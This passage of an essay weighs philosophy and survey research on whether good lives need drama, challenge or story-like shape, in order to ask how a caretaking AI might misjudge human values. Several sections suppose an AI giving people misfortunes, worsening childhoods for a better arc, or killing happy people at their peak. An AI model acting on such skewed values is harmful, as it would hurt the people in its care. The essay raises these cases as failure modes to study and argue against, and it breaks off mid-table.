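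Some evidence comes from larger groups of people who no longer have to work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on people without jobs, cites a poll in which 67% of respondents agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Yet for retirees, the review reports only a possible small drop in the kind of well-being that includes a sense of purpose, along with a risk of cognitive decline. These harms matter, but they are smaller than one would expect from the poll. However, most retirees have a career to look back on, and someone who never had to work might do worse.

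### Lowered expectations

Another objection is that contented people may have stopped hoping for anything better. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived with deprivation for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that their lives are good. James discusses Tolstoy's account of Russian peasants who accepted illness and misfortune without protest and who were, Tolstoy believed, perfectly happy.

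James admired this but thought that Tolstoy went too far. He contrasts it with the report of Walter Wyckoff, who took a job as an unskilled labourer tearing down buildings at West Point. Wyckoff found no pride in the work, only monotony and a longing for the signal to stop, and he called the men's lives "hard, barren, hopeless". He was also a visitor who could leave, but he had at least done the work, and his account is a reason not to rely on a novelist's judgment that the poor are content.

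The objection applies when people are content only because they can't have anything better, or don't know about it. Mill similarly distinguished happiness from mere content. He thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, because people who know both kinds of pleasure prefer the human kind. The same test can count in favour of a quiet life. A villager who has lived in the city, liked it, and then moved back for good has not just lowered her expectations. Karnofsky imagines a similar test for whole societies. People in a waiting room choose among doors to different worlds, and they can arrange to return after ten years and choose again. If most of those who chose the quiet world chose it again, that would be good evidence for contentment, although some might do so only out of habit.

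People can also adapt to hardship and then praise it. James quotes a sermon by Phillips Brooks that urges the poor man to learn to love poverty, so that he would feel some regret at leaving it if he grew rich. A man who took this advice might sincerely say that struggle had made him who he was. His testimony would deserve as much caution as that of Tolstoy's peasants. An AI would be biased toward drama if it dismissed contented people as having settled for too little but took every survivor's praise of hardship at face value.

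The objection is much weaker in a rich and safe society, because people there would have much less deprivation to get used to. It applies again if someone can make people content by altering their minds.

### Feeling bored and being boring

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI has gone well, that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and that people can change human nature as they like. In such a world, nobody would have to feel bored. *Utopic Nightmares*, a forum post, suggests that people might edit boredom out of themselves, along with hate and anger, once further progress no longer benefited them much.

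Removing the feeling of boredom might not remove the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book, the remaining worry is that people's lives could be objectively boring even if they found them fascinating. Subjective boredom is a feeling, while objective interestingness is supposed to be the fact that an activity or a life deserves interest. Joe, the man in section four who counts blades of grass, may never be bored, but most people would still call his counting uninteresting.

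Technology may not be able to supply unlimited interestingness. There may be only so many profound truths that a human being can understand, and someone who lived for a billion years might exhaust them, and perhaps all the possible kinds of great art too. Bostrom suggests that people could respond by learning to appreciate ever finer differences. According to the Bayesian Investor blog's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), the book spends many pages on whether long lives and astronomical numbers of people would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The discussion mainly convinced the reviewer that he was confused.

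Bostrom argues that insights into Shakespeare may run out after a few decades of study, but the enjoyment of tea does not. He supposes that the 162,330th cup could be as good as one drunk a century earlier. That number is one more than the number of table legs Peer carved in Egan's novel, almost certainly a deliberate reference, and Bostrom seems to be asking what is so bad about Peer's contentment. He also points out that if the most valuable experiences were those that taught us most relative to what we already knew, nothing in adult life would compare with a one-year-old's first toy xylophone. In his view, even a society that had stopped developing could have variety, much as a kaleidoscope keeps producing new patterns from the same few rules.

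The Astral Codex Ten reviewer wishes Bostrom had written a story set in this world, and doubts that he could write one himself about lives that outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful. He considers this a fair test, and it is a good way to find gaps in the plan. For example, he notices that weightlifting would be much less exciting if a computer could predict from each person's genes and training exactly how much they would lift. The test is much less reliable for judging whether the people in the story have good lives, because Hudson's winter would fail it.

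Whether objective interestingness matters to the person living the life depends partly on what it consists of. Suppose a life must be unusual to be interesting. A woman spends a long life studying mosses and bringing up her children, and she loves it. Too far away for any signal to reach her, a trillion other people live almost exactly the same life. Her life is much less unusual than she thinks, but the other lives change nothing in hers, and it's hard to see how they could make it worse for her. The repetition would bother only someone who looked at all the lives together. A powerful AI in charge of them might look at them that way, and it could be tempted to make some more distinctive by giving them misfortunes.

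If interestingness instead means real depth, the kind found in mosses but not in a tally of blades of grass, philosophers disagree about whether a contented person would benefit from more of it. The philosopher Peter Railton, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), holds that whatever is good for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. *AI Wellbeing* also describes Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, a quiet philosopher who wants peace and contemplation instead of sensory pleasure. If Stoicus saw the alternatives clearly and still felt no attraction to a more interesting life, then on Railton's view such a life would do him no good. Objective list theories hold that some things improve a person's life even if the person would feel no attraction to them, and interestingness could be one of them.

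Interestingness still has some importance under Railton's condition, because people who had edited out their boredom might have wanted it back if they had understood what they were losing. *Against Against Boredom* offers one way to explain this loss, a toy theory in which an agent acts to keep as many future states as possible within reach. A person who never tired of table legs might lose most of those futures. But on this theory, the value lies in having possibilities open, and a healthy person in a peaceful town can have many of them without anything dramatic ever happening.

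Many people do want interesting lives, and for them being interesting matters on either view. James thought that every ideal had to contain some novelty, but he meant novelty for the person who held it. He observed that staying out of the gutter, which a comfortable professor never has to think about, is an absorbing ambition for someone else. People can also be wrong about what they have achieved, in a way that someone who drinks tea because it is pleasant can't be. A scholar who wanted to discover something important would have reason to mind if her work turned out to be trivial, however much she had enjoyed it.

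## Whether a good life needs the shape of a story

The scholar with the trivial results could have had just as many pleasant days as a colleague whose work mattered. If the colleague still had the better life, something besides pleasant days must count. It may be how the events of a life fit together, as they do in a story. That would offer another defence of drama, because if a good life has the shape of a story, and stories need conflict, then people in a peaceful world would be missing something.

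### Two lives with the same total

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, but Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

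They would have to be wrong if a life were only as good as the sum of its moments. Suppose the four quarters of the first life score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the second score 8, 6, 4 and 2. If *w<sub>t</sub>* is how well off the person is in quarter *t*, the sum is

$$V = \sum_t w_t$$

and both lives come to 20. Velleman doesn't insist that the first life is better. He needs only the weaker claim that a reasonable person could think so, because adding up moments rules that out from the start. He also points out that nobody reads the early chapters of a biography and thinks that the subject now has fifteen good years in the bank.

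Velleman doubts the philosopher Michael Slote's suggestion that later years simply count for more. A politician choosing between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties probably wouldn't much mind which he got if he knew nothing else about his life. But he would mind if he knew that the early success came before a sudden fall and the late success came after a long climb.

The direction of change is only part of the explanation. Suppose the politician's years of struggle end because he wins the lottery and retires. An election victory would have improved his fortunes just as much, but it would also have made the struggle worthwhile instead of irrelevant.

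So Velleman thinks later events can change what earlier ones contribute to a life. In another of his examples, ten unhappy years of marriage end either in divorce and an immediate, happy remarriage or in happiness with the same partner. The two lives are equally good from day to day, but the bad years are wasted in the first, whereas the later happiness in the second is built on them. He thinks people want to learn from a tragedy for the same reason, so that it will have contributed something good to their lives. A victim urged to learn from it could reasonably answer, "No, I think I'll read a book instead," if only the value of the lesson mattered.

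In *Living, and thinking about it*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jason Riis argue instead that the order of events matters only because it affects how people feel. A rich lunch and a strenuous game of tennis go better in one order than in the other, but once the feelings are fixed, rearranging those feelings doesn't change the total. They describe a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end makes a horrible noise. The scratch ruins only the memory of the experience, although people say it ruins the whole experience. A philosophical essay also called *Well-Being and Time* similarly holds that narrative facts matter to well-being only when they affect experience.

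This seems a good reply to the bare comparison of 2, 4, 6, 8 with 8, 6, 4, 2. It's less convincing about the marriage, because people usually want their marriage to succeed, not just the feelings that come with success. Kahneman and Riis themselves say that people care deeply about the narrative of their lives. An AI that looked after people would have to take that into account whichever side is right.

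### From shape to conflict

To defend drama on this basis, one would also have to show that the lives with the best shape make the best stories, and that the best stories contain conflict. Velleman rejects the first claim. He says that the story of an improving life is the story of a better life, but that this doesn't make it a better story to tell or hear. Yudkowsky, as section four described, also thinks that the best story and the best life meet different standards.

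Velleman's examples compare lives that already contain trouble. They suggest that ten bad years that lead to something good are better than ten that don't, but not that the couple did better than neighbours who were happy from the wedding onward. Velleman describes the harm of an instructive misfortune as somehow cancelled, which would leave a person no better off than someone who never suffered it. He allows that a person might have reason to prefer great joys and sorrows to unbroken contentment, given the same total well-being, but he says there may also be reasons for the opposite preference.

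The equal totals matter too, because the easiest way for an AI to make lives improve over time would be to make childhoods worse. It could turn a life of 8, 8, 8, 8 into one of 2, 4, 6, 8, which slopes upward but has 12 fewer units of well-being. Velleman can't reject this plan on the total alone, because he thinks that some bad turns in a life story may outweigh any amount of momentary well-being. But he also holds that what is good for someone at a particular moment is a real good for them, and that their interest in the whole life doesn't automatically override it. So a child's misery counts against the plan even if it makes for a better life story.

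If a well-earned reward adds more to a life than a windfall, that is another reason to protect challenge. But later events can change the meaning of earlier ones without any crisis. A boy might spend dull Sundays learning his grandmother's language, then use it at fifty to read her letters. Two brothers who drifted apart for no particular reason might start going fishing together. Something was dull or missing beforehand in both cases, so they don't support a life without any low points, but people will have low points like these without an AI creating them.

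Velleman's argument is also about individual lives, and it's unclear whether it extends to a town or a civilisation. He argues that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about the order of its good and bad moments, and no order is better for it than any other. The same may be true of a civilisation, which has no point of view of its own. An AI that thought a peaceful century was worse for lacking a plot would have to explain who was worse off. Some citizens do care about their country's story, but the AI could ask them what they want, and they might well choose an uneventful period.

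### People who don't live their lives as stories

In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson (2004) distinguishes the claim that people typically experience their lives as a story from the claim that they must do so to live well. He thinks both are false, and that philosophers who say people need a life story are really describing themselves.

Strawson calls people "Diachronic" if they naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. "Episodic" people don't feel this, although they know that they are the same human being throughout. He counts himself as fairly Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up to meet him, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self who is now remembering it. He has no sense of his life as a narrative and isn't interested in what he has made of it.

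Strawson denies that people who don't see their lives as stories are worse off. The past can shape someone who doesn't think about it, just as musicians improve through practice sessions they don't remember. Montaigne complained of a very bad memory, but he was famous for his friendship with Étienne de La Boétie. Strawson suspects that looking for a story in one's life usually does more harm than good, because each retelling smooths and alters the facts.

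Several philosophers have answered Strawson. *Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that his argument rests on his report of his own experience, and that a life of the kind he describes would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Patrick Stokes, in *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience?*, argues that Strawson needs a proper account of what being Diachronic is like before he can show that nothing of ethical importance depends on it. Stokes takes such an account from Kierkegaard. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson has found a limit to the narrative view, with very few exceptions to it, but no alternative.

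The complaint about self-report is fair, but it applies equally to philosophers who report that their own lives are quests. The objection about integrity would be more serious if Episodic people couldn't keep promises, but it seems possible to know you made a promise and feel bound by it without feeling that your present self was there when you made it. Even if the critics are right that Episodic people lack continuity and integrity, someone could have plenty of both after eighty quiet years in one village.

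This doesn't refute Velleman, because a life can get better, or redeem its bad years, without the person living it thinking of it as a story. But it suggests that people differ in how much they care whether their lives have this kind of shape. An AI that arranged a satisfying arc for Strawson would give him something he has said he doesn't want.

### Whether stories need conflict

The other step in the argument was that good stories contain conflict. Le Guin (1986), in *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction*, tells a half-joking prehistory of this belief. Early humans in warm climates gathered most of their food, she writes, and could live well on about fifteen hours' work a week. Some of the restless ones used the spare time to hunt mammoths. They came back with meat, ivory and a story, and the story mattered most. A hunt in which a mammoth falls on somebody is easier to make gripping than a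 day spent picking wild oats, laughing at a friend's joke and watching newts. In her account, the gatherers soon became minor characters in the hunters' story.

Le Guin's joke illustrates the reporting bias described in section one, and its point doesn't depend on whether her figure of fifteen hours is right. She also rejects the hunt as a model for fiction and says a novel can be more like a bag, which holds many different things in relation to one another. She accepts that conflict may be one of those relations, and that struggle may even be a necessary element, but she calls it "absurd" to reduce narrative to conflict. She says the oat story is hard to tell but not impossible.

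Kishōtenketsu, a four-part plot structure that comes from Chinese poetry and is common in Japanese prose and four-panel comics, shows one way to tell a story without conflict. The first part introduces a situation and the second develops it. The third brings in something that seems unrelated, and the fourth shows how it all fits together. For example, a woman on an island salts some fish and packs them in a jar. In a distant city, a student lies awake listening to the traffic. Then the student opens a parcel and smells the harbour. Nobody in this story opposes anybody else. If the story holds the reader's interest, it's because the reader wonders what the student has to do with the fish.

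The essay *The significance of plot without conflict* calls the Western belief that plot and conflict are inseparable "insular nonsense" and claims that this structure exposes it. That goes a little far, since a determined reader could call the student's homesickness a conflict, and a writer could fill the four parts with sword fights. But if homesickness counts as conflict, the claim that stories need conflict is no longer an argument for drama, because a world at peace would still have homesick students.

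Whether readers feel that a story lacks something also depends on what they are used to. In The Millions' *The Moon Is Beautiful Tonight*, a writer recalls that workshop friends often said the writer's stories had no conflict. The writer connects this with East Asian storytelling, but admits that the connection is a generalisation. An AI trained mainly on English-language fiction might treat one tradition's taste as universal, although the village festivals in section three show that models can write plots with very little conflict.

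Kishōtenketsu still needs surprise and contrast. So even someone who wanted their life to read like a story would need it to be only somewhat eventful, and something as small as an unexpected parcel might be enough.

### How people rate whole lives

In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Diener, Wirtz and Oishi had people rate descriptions of lives. Participants preferred a wonderful life that ended abruptly to the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They also found that a terrible life seemed better with some moderately bad years added at the end. They named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

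In a hypothetical life of 30 years at 9 points each, adding five years at 6 raises the total from 270 to 300 but lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6. If the 30 years are at −9 and the added five are at −6, the total gets worse and the average improves. Oddly, then, the ratings moved with the average and against the total. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because adding moderate years in the middle of a life had a weaker effect than adding them at the end.

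These ratings are mostly evidence of how people judge a life once it's over. Someone can admire a short, brilliant life and still want another five pleasant years for themselves. An AI that treated the ratings as instructions would have a reason to kill happy people at their peak.

The effect also extends to people's own lives. Kahneman and Riis describe an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in which the water warmed by one degree but was still unpleasant. The longer trial contained more pain but left a better memory, which could lead people to choose it when asked which one to repeat. So people looking back on their own pain, as a kind of spectator, can make the same mistake about it.

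A later experiment distinguishes more clearly between how a life feels to the person living it and how it looks to a reader. For *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) asked 68 American students to rate short biographies from 0 to 100. One described Alex, who discovers a drug at 35 and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. The students rated the goodness of his life at 86. When the biography added that people discovered after his death that the drug caused birth defects, the score fell to 58. Ratings of his happiness also fell, from 85 to 72, although Alex never heard the news. The students' knowledge as readers seems to have affected their estimate of what Alex felt.

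Rozin and Stellar also tested whether a good life is just a good story. They first asked 30 students to rate how good a story each life was, and these ratings closely matched ratings of how good the lives were, with a correlation of 0.84. But those students had mostly taken "good story" to mean one with a happy ending. When the researchers asked 38 others how interesting a book or film each life would make, the correlation fell to 0.06. Velleman drew the same distinction between the story of a better life and a story that is better to hear.

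The most interesting life belonged to José, a political activist who spends 40 years in a terrible prison and becomes a national hero only after his death, but it ranked second from bottom for how good a life it was. Jerry, who works hard, brings up two children in a small town, goes fly-fishing and dies at 75, had the least interesting life and the second best. The students who rated the lives also rated how good each would be for a child of their own. For the biographies with posthumous twists and their counterparts, these ratings were similar to the ones they gave for themselves, which makes it less likely that they were judging only as an audience.

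The experiment doesn't rule out a taste for an interesting life. More interesting lives tended to get somewhat higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.48 among lives with happy endings and 0.38 among those with unhappy endings. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with only seven or eight lives in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest preference.

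## What people say and show they want

Larger surveys have asked people directly what kind of life they would like. Several of them use the idea of a psychologically rich life, which the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate describe in *A psychologically rich life* (2021) as one with a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. They compare it with two more familiar ideals, a happy life, which is comfortable and secure, and a meaningful life, which has a purpose. According to the news site Quartz, studying abroad, reading *Ulysses* or living through a war could make a life richer in this sense.

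A psychologically rich life is roughly an eventful one that also changes how a person sees the world. Because it can include both good and bad experiences, someone who wants such a life might want drama, challenge, or just more travel.

### One life out of three

Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose just one of three lives: happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. *An Infectious Silver Lining* reports a sample of almost 4,000. The happy life was the most common choice in every country, chosen by between 49.7% and 69.9% of people, according to Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*. The meaningful life usually came second. The share choosing the rich life ranged from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany, and Wirz and colleagues give the average as 14%.

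A forced choice shows what people put first, but not how much they want of anything else. Suppose everyone in a country wanted a life that was 60% happy, 25% meaningful and 15% rich. All of them would choose the happy life, and the survey would record no demand for richness. *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"* (Young, 2021) reports that the actual participants also described their ideal lives by picking features from a list, and that they chose elements of all three. So 14% probably underestimates how many people want some richness. It's a better estimate of how many would give up a good deal for it, although some of them may have assumed that an interesting life would also be fairly happy.

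A checklist can also suggest answers that people wouldn't have given on their own. In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan points out that when Oishi's team asked people to describe their ideal life, they used words such as family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly appeared once the researchers offered a checklist that contained it. Kashdan's criticism is more telling because he has spent his career studying curiosity and wanted the idea to succeed. Still, few people would come up with a phrase like "perspective-changing" unprompted, even if they wanted such experiences.

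Oishi and colleagues also took a less direct approach, asking 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said richer. Among the Koreans, fewer said happier (27.6%) and slightly more said more meaningful (37.4%).

These figures are much higher than 14%, and Scientific American takes them as a sign that the indirect question reveals a wish that the direct one misses. But the indirect question offered three answers, so people picking at random would choose "richer" a third of the time. It also asked how life would have differed, not which difference people minded most. A man who turned down a job abroad might regret losing the salary and still truthfully answer "richer". And the regret that Scientific American quotes, about not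 going to a four-year college and missing some interesting experiences, is a wish for more to have happened, not for danger.

### "Interesting" and "dramatic" in one answer

*Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life* (Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen, 2022) asked 707 Swedes to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it was that their lives fitted each of four descriptions, rather than making them choose one.

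| Description of the life | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Economic security, the means to good health, access to what one needs | 8.24 |
| "Happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable" | 7.68 |
| "Meaningful, purposeful, fulfilling, virtuous and dedicated" | 7.36 |
| "Psychologically rich, eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising" | 6.46 |

These Swedes cared least about the rich life, but they still rated it above the middle of the scale. Their ratings for the happy life and the rich life were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. This suggests that people don't divide neatly into those who want calm and those who want excitement, because a high rating for one life would then have gone with a low rating for the other.

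Each description contains five adjectives but gets a single rating, which doesn't show how much drama people want. Someone who would give 8 to "psychologically rich", 7 to "eventful", 9 to "interesting", 2 to "dramatic" and 6 to "surprising" averages 6.4, very close to the actual result. Someone who would give every word a 6 or a 7 has a similar average but wants far more drama. The rating for the happy life has the same problem, since a person can want to be happy without wanting life to be simple. In a second survey, Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen asked about the adjectives one at a time, but about the lives people had, not the lives they wanted.

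Two further surveys compared people's ratings of the happiness, welfare, meaning and richness of their lives with how good they thought their lives were. In the first, happiness, welfare and meaning all helped predict how good people thought their lives were, but richness narrowly failed to improve the prediction. In the second, which asked people to compare themselves with the median, richness did improve on the prediction from the other three. All participants were Swedes who had responded to Facebook advertisements, so the exact averages may not hold elsewhere.

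The bundling of interest with drama goes back to how psychologists measure richness. On the Good Life Scale, people rate how interesting, dramatic, psychologically rich, uneventful and monotonous their lives have been. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, gave the scale to 2,644 American Facebook users and found that a model treating happiness, meaning and richness as three separate kinds of good life fitted the answers poorly. But richness was distinct from a general tendency to describe one's life positively, more so than happiness or meaning. So the scale seems to measure something distinct that mixes interest with drama.

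Kashdan reports a draft reanalysis by other researchers that separates novelty from hardship. In the original data for another richness questionnaire, questions about novelty formed one cluster and questions about boredom another. A question about having had "a lot of difficult experiences" was only weakly related to the others, and the final version of the questionnaire omits it. If the reanalysis holds up, people whose lives are full of novelty don't reliably report more hardship, and an AI could supply novelty without hardship.

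### Grief in a rich life

Kashdan's sharpest objection is that if an experience counts as rich whenever it is interesting and changes someone's outlook, then starvation or a death in the family can count, and more pain might even make an experience richer. Under this definition, food poisoning would enrich the life of Kashdan's imagined traveler, who eats the wrong thing in Bali, hallucinates for two days and comes home a different person.

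Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, offer some evidence on which painful feelings go with rich lives. They asked 158 students, and later 435 American adults, how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month, and how happy, meaningful and rich their lives were. They then used statistical methods to find a small set of emotions that predicted each kind of life. Grief predicted a rich life in both groups, along with passion and delight among the students and thrill and compassion among the adults.

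Oishi and Cha checked how stable this was by repeating the selection on 100 resampled versions of the data. The procedure kept grief in about 90% of runs for the students and 80% for the adults. But the estimated effect was tiny. In the main analysis, grief's coefficient was 0.018 among the students, compared with 0.148 for passion, and it rounded to zero among the adults. Oishi and Cha call their results preliminary.

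Even a large effect would not mean that people want grief, because the participants reported what they had felt, not what they would choose. A widow could call her life rich, partly because of her long marriage and its end, and still give up much of that richness to have her husband back. Grief also usually follows the loss of someone important, so people with many close friends will tend to grieve more often than people with none. Other bad feelings, such as dejection in the students and hate and embarrassment in the adults, were associated with less rich lives, which suggests that misery in general is not enriching.

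### Turning down perfect happiness

When surveyed, most people say their ideal life would include some sadness. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine regions to rate their ideal balance of happiness and sadness from 0 (only sadness) to 100 (only happiness). Fewer than one in ten chose 100. Across the qualities in the study, people's ideals for themselves clustered at 70% to 80% of the maximum.

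The answers about health make it harder to read this as a vote for some trouble in life. More than a third of participants chose complete health, but many others did not, and presumably few of them hoped to be ill. Some people avoid the ends of any scale or can't take perfection seriously. The gap between health and happiness needs another explanation, and it is likely that people think sadness is the right response to some events. They want to be able to mourn if a friend dies, but that doesn't mean they want the friend to die.

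Another reason for caution is that people's ideals seem to stay fairly close to what they are used to, as Callard suggested in section five. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, only modestly above current life expectancy. When Hornsey and colleagues offered an imaginary pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29.3% wanted to live forever. Similarly, a student who says yes to a psychologically rich life is probably picturing a year abroad rather than extreme hardship.

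### Differences between countries and between people

Ideals also vary by culture. Hornsey and colleagues found that ideals averaged 74 out of 100 in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, and 80 in the other five regions. They connect this with traditions that see good and bad as intertwined and always changing, so that trying to hold on to the maximum makes little sense. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 61 countries and concluded that wanting the greatest possible happiness is mainly a feature of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

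We can't infer that everyone else wants more excitement. The alternatives that Krys and colleagues discuss include meaning, harmony, spirituality and family, and harmony is closer to the opposite of drama. People can also accept that bad times will come without wanting them. In a second study by Hornsey and colleagues, which covered 27 countries, Germany and Singapore had nearly identical average ideals, at 72 and 73. Yet in Oishi's survey, Germany had the largest share of people choosing a psychologically rich life, and Singapore had the smallest.

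The rich life also appeals to people outside the West. Quartz reports that 16% of participants in each of Japan, Korea and India chose it, almost as many as in Germany, and that it was no more popular in wealthier countries. The desire to feel excitement may vary more between cultures. Hornsey and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans wanted to maximise positive emotions more than Chinese people did, especially energetic ones such as excitement.

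In 2001, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people rank Schwartz's broader set of values, described in section two. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, along with teachers and students from more than 50, and found much the same order almost everywhere. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest, security was in the middle, and stimulation was near the bottom, with power and tradition. This fits the other surveys, in which people want excitement but want several other things more. Self-direction, which covers some kinds of challenge, ranks much higher than stimulation. Security ranked higher in the language models' answers in section three than it does among people here, though the questionnaires were different.

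Individuals probably differ more than countries do. Bonner and colleagues found that openness to new experience correlated more strongly with reporting a rich life (0.37) than a happy one (0.17). Young reports that people with rich lives also tended to be politically liberal and in favour of social change, while people with happy or meaningful lives leaned toward keeping things as they are. Kashdan takes the link with politics as a sign that certain people value richness and that a life can be good without it.

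Most of this evidence concerns who *has* a rich life, which may differ from who wants one. Students who studied abroad came back with higher richness scores than those who stayed on campus, though the groups had started out alike. Their happiness and sense of meaning didn't change. Westgate suspects that the wish for a rich life fades with age. She told Quartz that young adults put up with hostels in order to explore, while older people turn to family and close friends. That sounds right, but showing it would require following the same people for decades.

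### Effort that people avoid and effort they seek

People's behavior might be better evidence than their words, and on its face it counts against a love of challenge. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* cites several experiments in which participants chose the less effortful option on the vast majority of trials. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, note that people will even give up money and time to avoid mental effort. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes an experiment by Vogel and colleagues in which participants were willing to accept pain instead of hard thinking.

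But Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that people value effort even though they also tend to avoid it. People sometimes choose an activity, such as running an ultramarathon, because it is hard, and they value a result more when they have worked for it.

Laboratory studies show that it is hard to tell a love of effort from other motives. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred an easy task to a harder one, though some occasionally chose the harder one, especially for a larger reward. How much the harder task slowed people down helped predict these choices, so some people who seemed to like difficulty may not have found the task very difficult.

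In another experiment, reported in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers even when the extra work earned them nothing. Some said the task was interesting or they wanted to stay in practice, while others didn't want to sit and wait. The researchers add that participants may have hoped to make a good impression.

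None of these tasks is much like a hobby. Sorting numbers is a chore that someone else has set, but a person who avoids it may go home and spend an hour on a hard Sudoku without being inconsistent. So the experiments don't refute the argument in section four that people value challenge for its own sake. They do show that people are choosy about it, and that making life harder in general would mostly add effort they would rather avoid.

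### Electric shocks in an empty room

One famous experiment seems to show that people prefer pain to having nothing to do. *Just think* (2014), by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, reported 11 studies in which people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with only their thoughts. Most did not enjoy it. In one study, 55 students first tried a mild electric shock, and three-quarters said they would pay not to feel it again. They then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Twenty-five of them pressed it, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women.

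Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing at all. Fox and colleagues disputed this in *Is thinking really aversive?*, pointing out that more than half of the participants never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time just thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had initially expected people to enjoy their thoughts, and the data had surprised them.

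Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, ran four experiments with 254 people to test whether people shock themselves to get a break from thinking. They adjusted the shock until each participant found it slightly painful, and then made it a little stronger. In the first experiment, participants had four buttons, which gave a weaker shock, the familiar one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button, although the weakest shock would have been enough if they only wanted a break from thinking. In a later experiment, people still shocked themselves when they had help thinking pleasant thoughts.

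Eder and colleagues suggest that many participants were curious about the shocks and how they would feel. Boredom may also have contributed, since people who reported more of it gave themselves more shocks. The pain was brief. By the published settings, a strong shock lasted about a seventh of a second, so ten would have taken less than two seconds out of fifteen minutes.

The experiment is good evidence that people dislike having nothing to do and like to find things out. It's poor evidence about peaceful lives, because a peaceful town has books, neighbours and gardens, while the laboratory had almost nothing to do. The participants also controlled the button, and nobody has shown that they would have welcomed shocks at times someone else chose.

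### The stories people enjoy and the lives they choose

People's control over their entertainment may explain much of the gap between what they choose to watch and how they plan to live. Someone who watches a film about a kidnapping can leave the room. The same gap appeared in section six, where the most interesting biography described one of the worst lives. People can want a lot of drama on screen and very little in their own lives without contradicting themselves, so an AI that counted the hours they spend on thrillers would learn mostly about what they like to watch.

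Some people choose unpleasant experiences in real life. Kashdan cites a 2025 paper with ten studies in which people who pursued psychological richness were more inclined to buy experiences that involved suffering, because they saw the suffering as a way to grow. This is a taste for challenge, or at least for discomfort chosen for a purpose.

The studies suggest that people do want eventful lives, but usually less than they want happiness, security and meaning. On the nine-country average, about 14% of people would put a varied and interesting life first, and many of the rest would also want a fair amount of variety and interest. There is very little evidence that this wish extends to danger and conflict. None of the survey figures separates "dramatic" from "interesting", and people in Karnofsky's survey gave a world without violent conflict one of the highest ratings.

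## When too much weight turns a real value into a distortion

The surveys in section seven suggest that people want some challenge and variety, though less than they want happiness and security. An AI could learn from text that people value challenge but give that value too much weight, just as a cook can be right that a soup needs salt and still add too much. The AI's taste for challenge could then be both a genuine human value and a distortion, because people really do want challenge, but the text led the AI to overweight it.

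This doesn't excuse every taste for drama. If people don't want conflict for its own sake, an AI that wanted more feuds would have a wrong value rather than too much of a right one. But how much weight an AI gives to challenge matters a great deal.

### A model of too much and too little

Suppose *c* measures how much challenge a life contains, and that such a life is worth

$$V(c) = 10c - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

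The numbers are invented for illustration. The first term is what people gain from challenge. The second is what they lose to exhaustion, injuries and time away from everything else, and it grows faster than the gain. A little more challenge adds about 10 − *c* per unit, which is a lot for someone who has almost none and nothing for someone who already has 10. The best life therefore has *c* = 10 and a value of 50.

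Now take an AI that understands the costs perfectly but multiplies the first term by *k*. It maximises 10*kc* − *c*²/2, so it chooses *c* = 10*k*. The people who live with that choice get

$$V(10k) = 50 - 50(k-1)^2$$

| Weight the AI gives challenge (*k*) | Challenge it chooses | What the life is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
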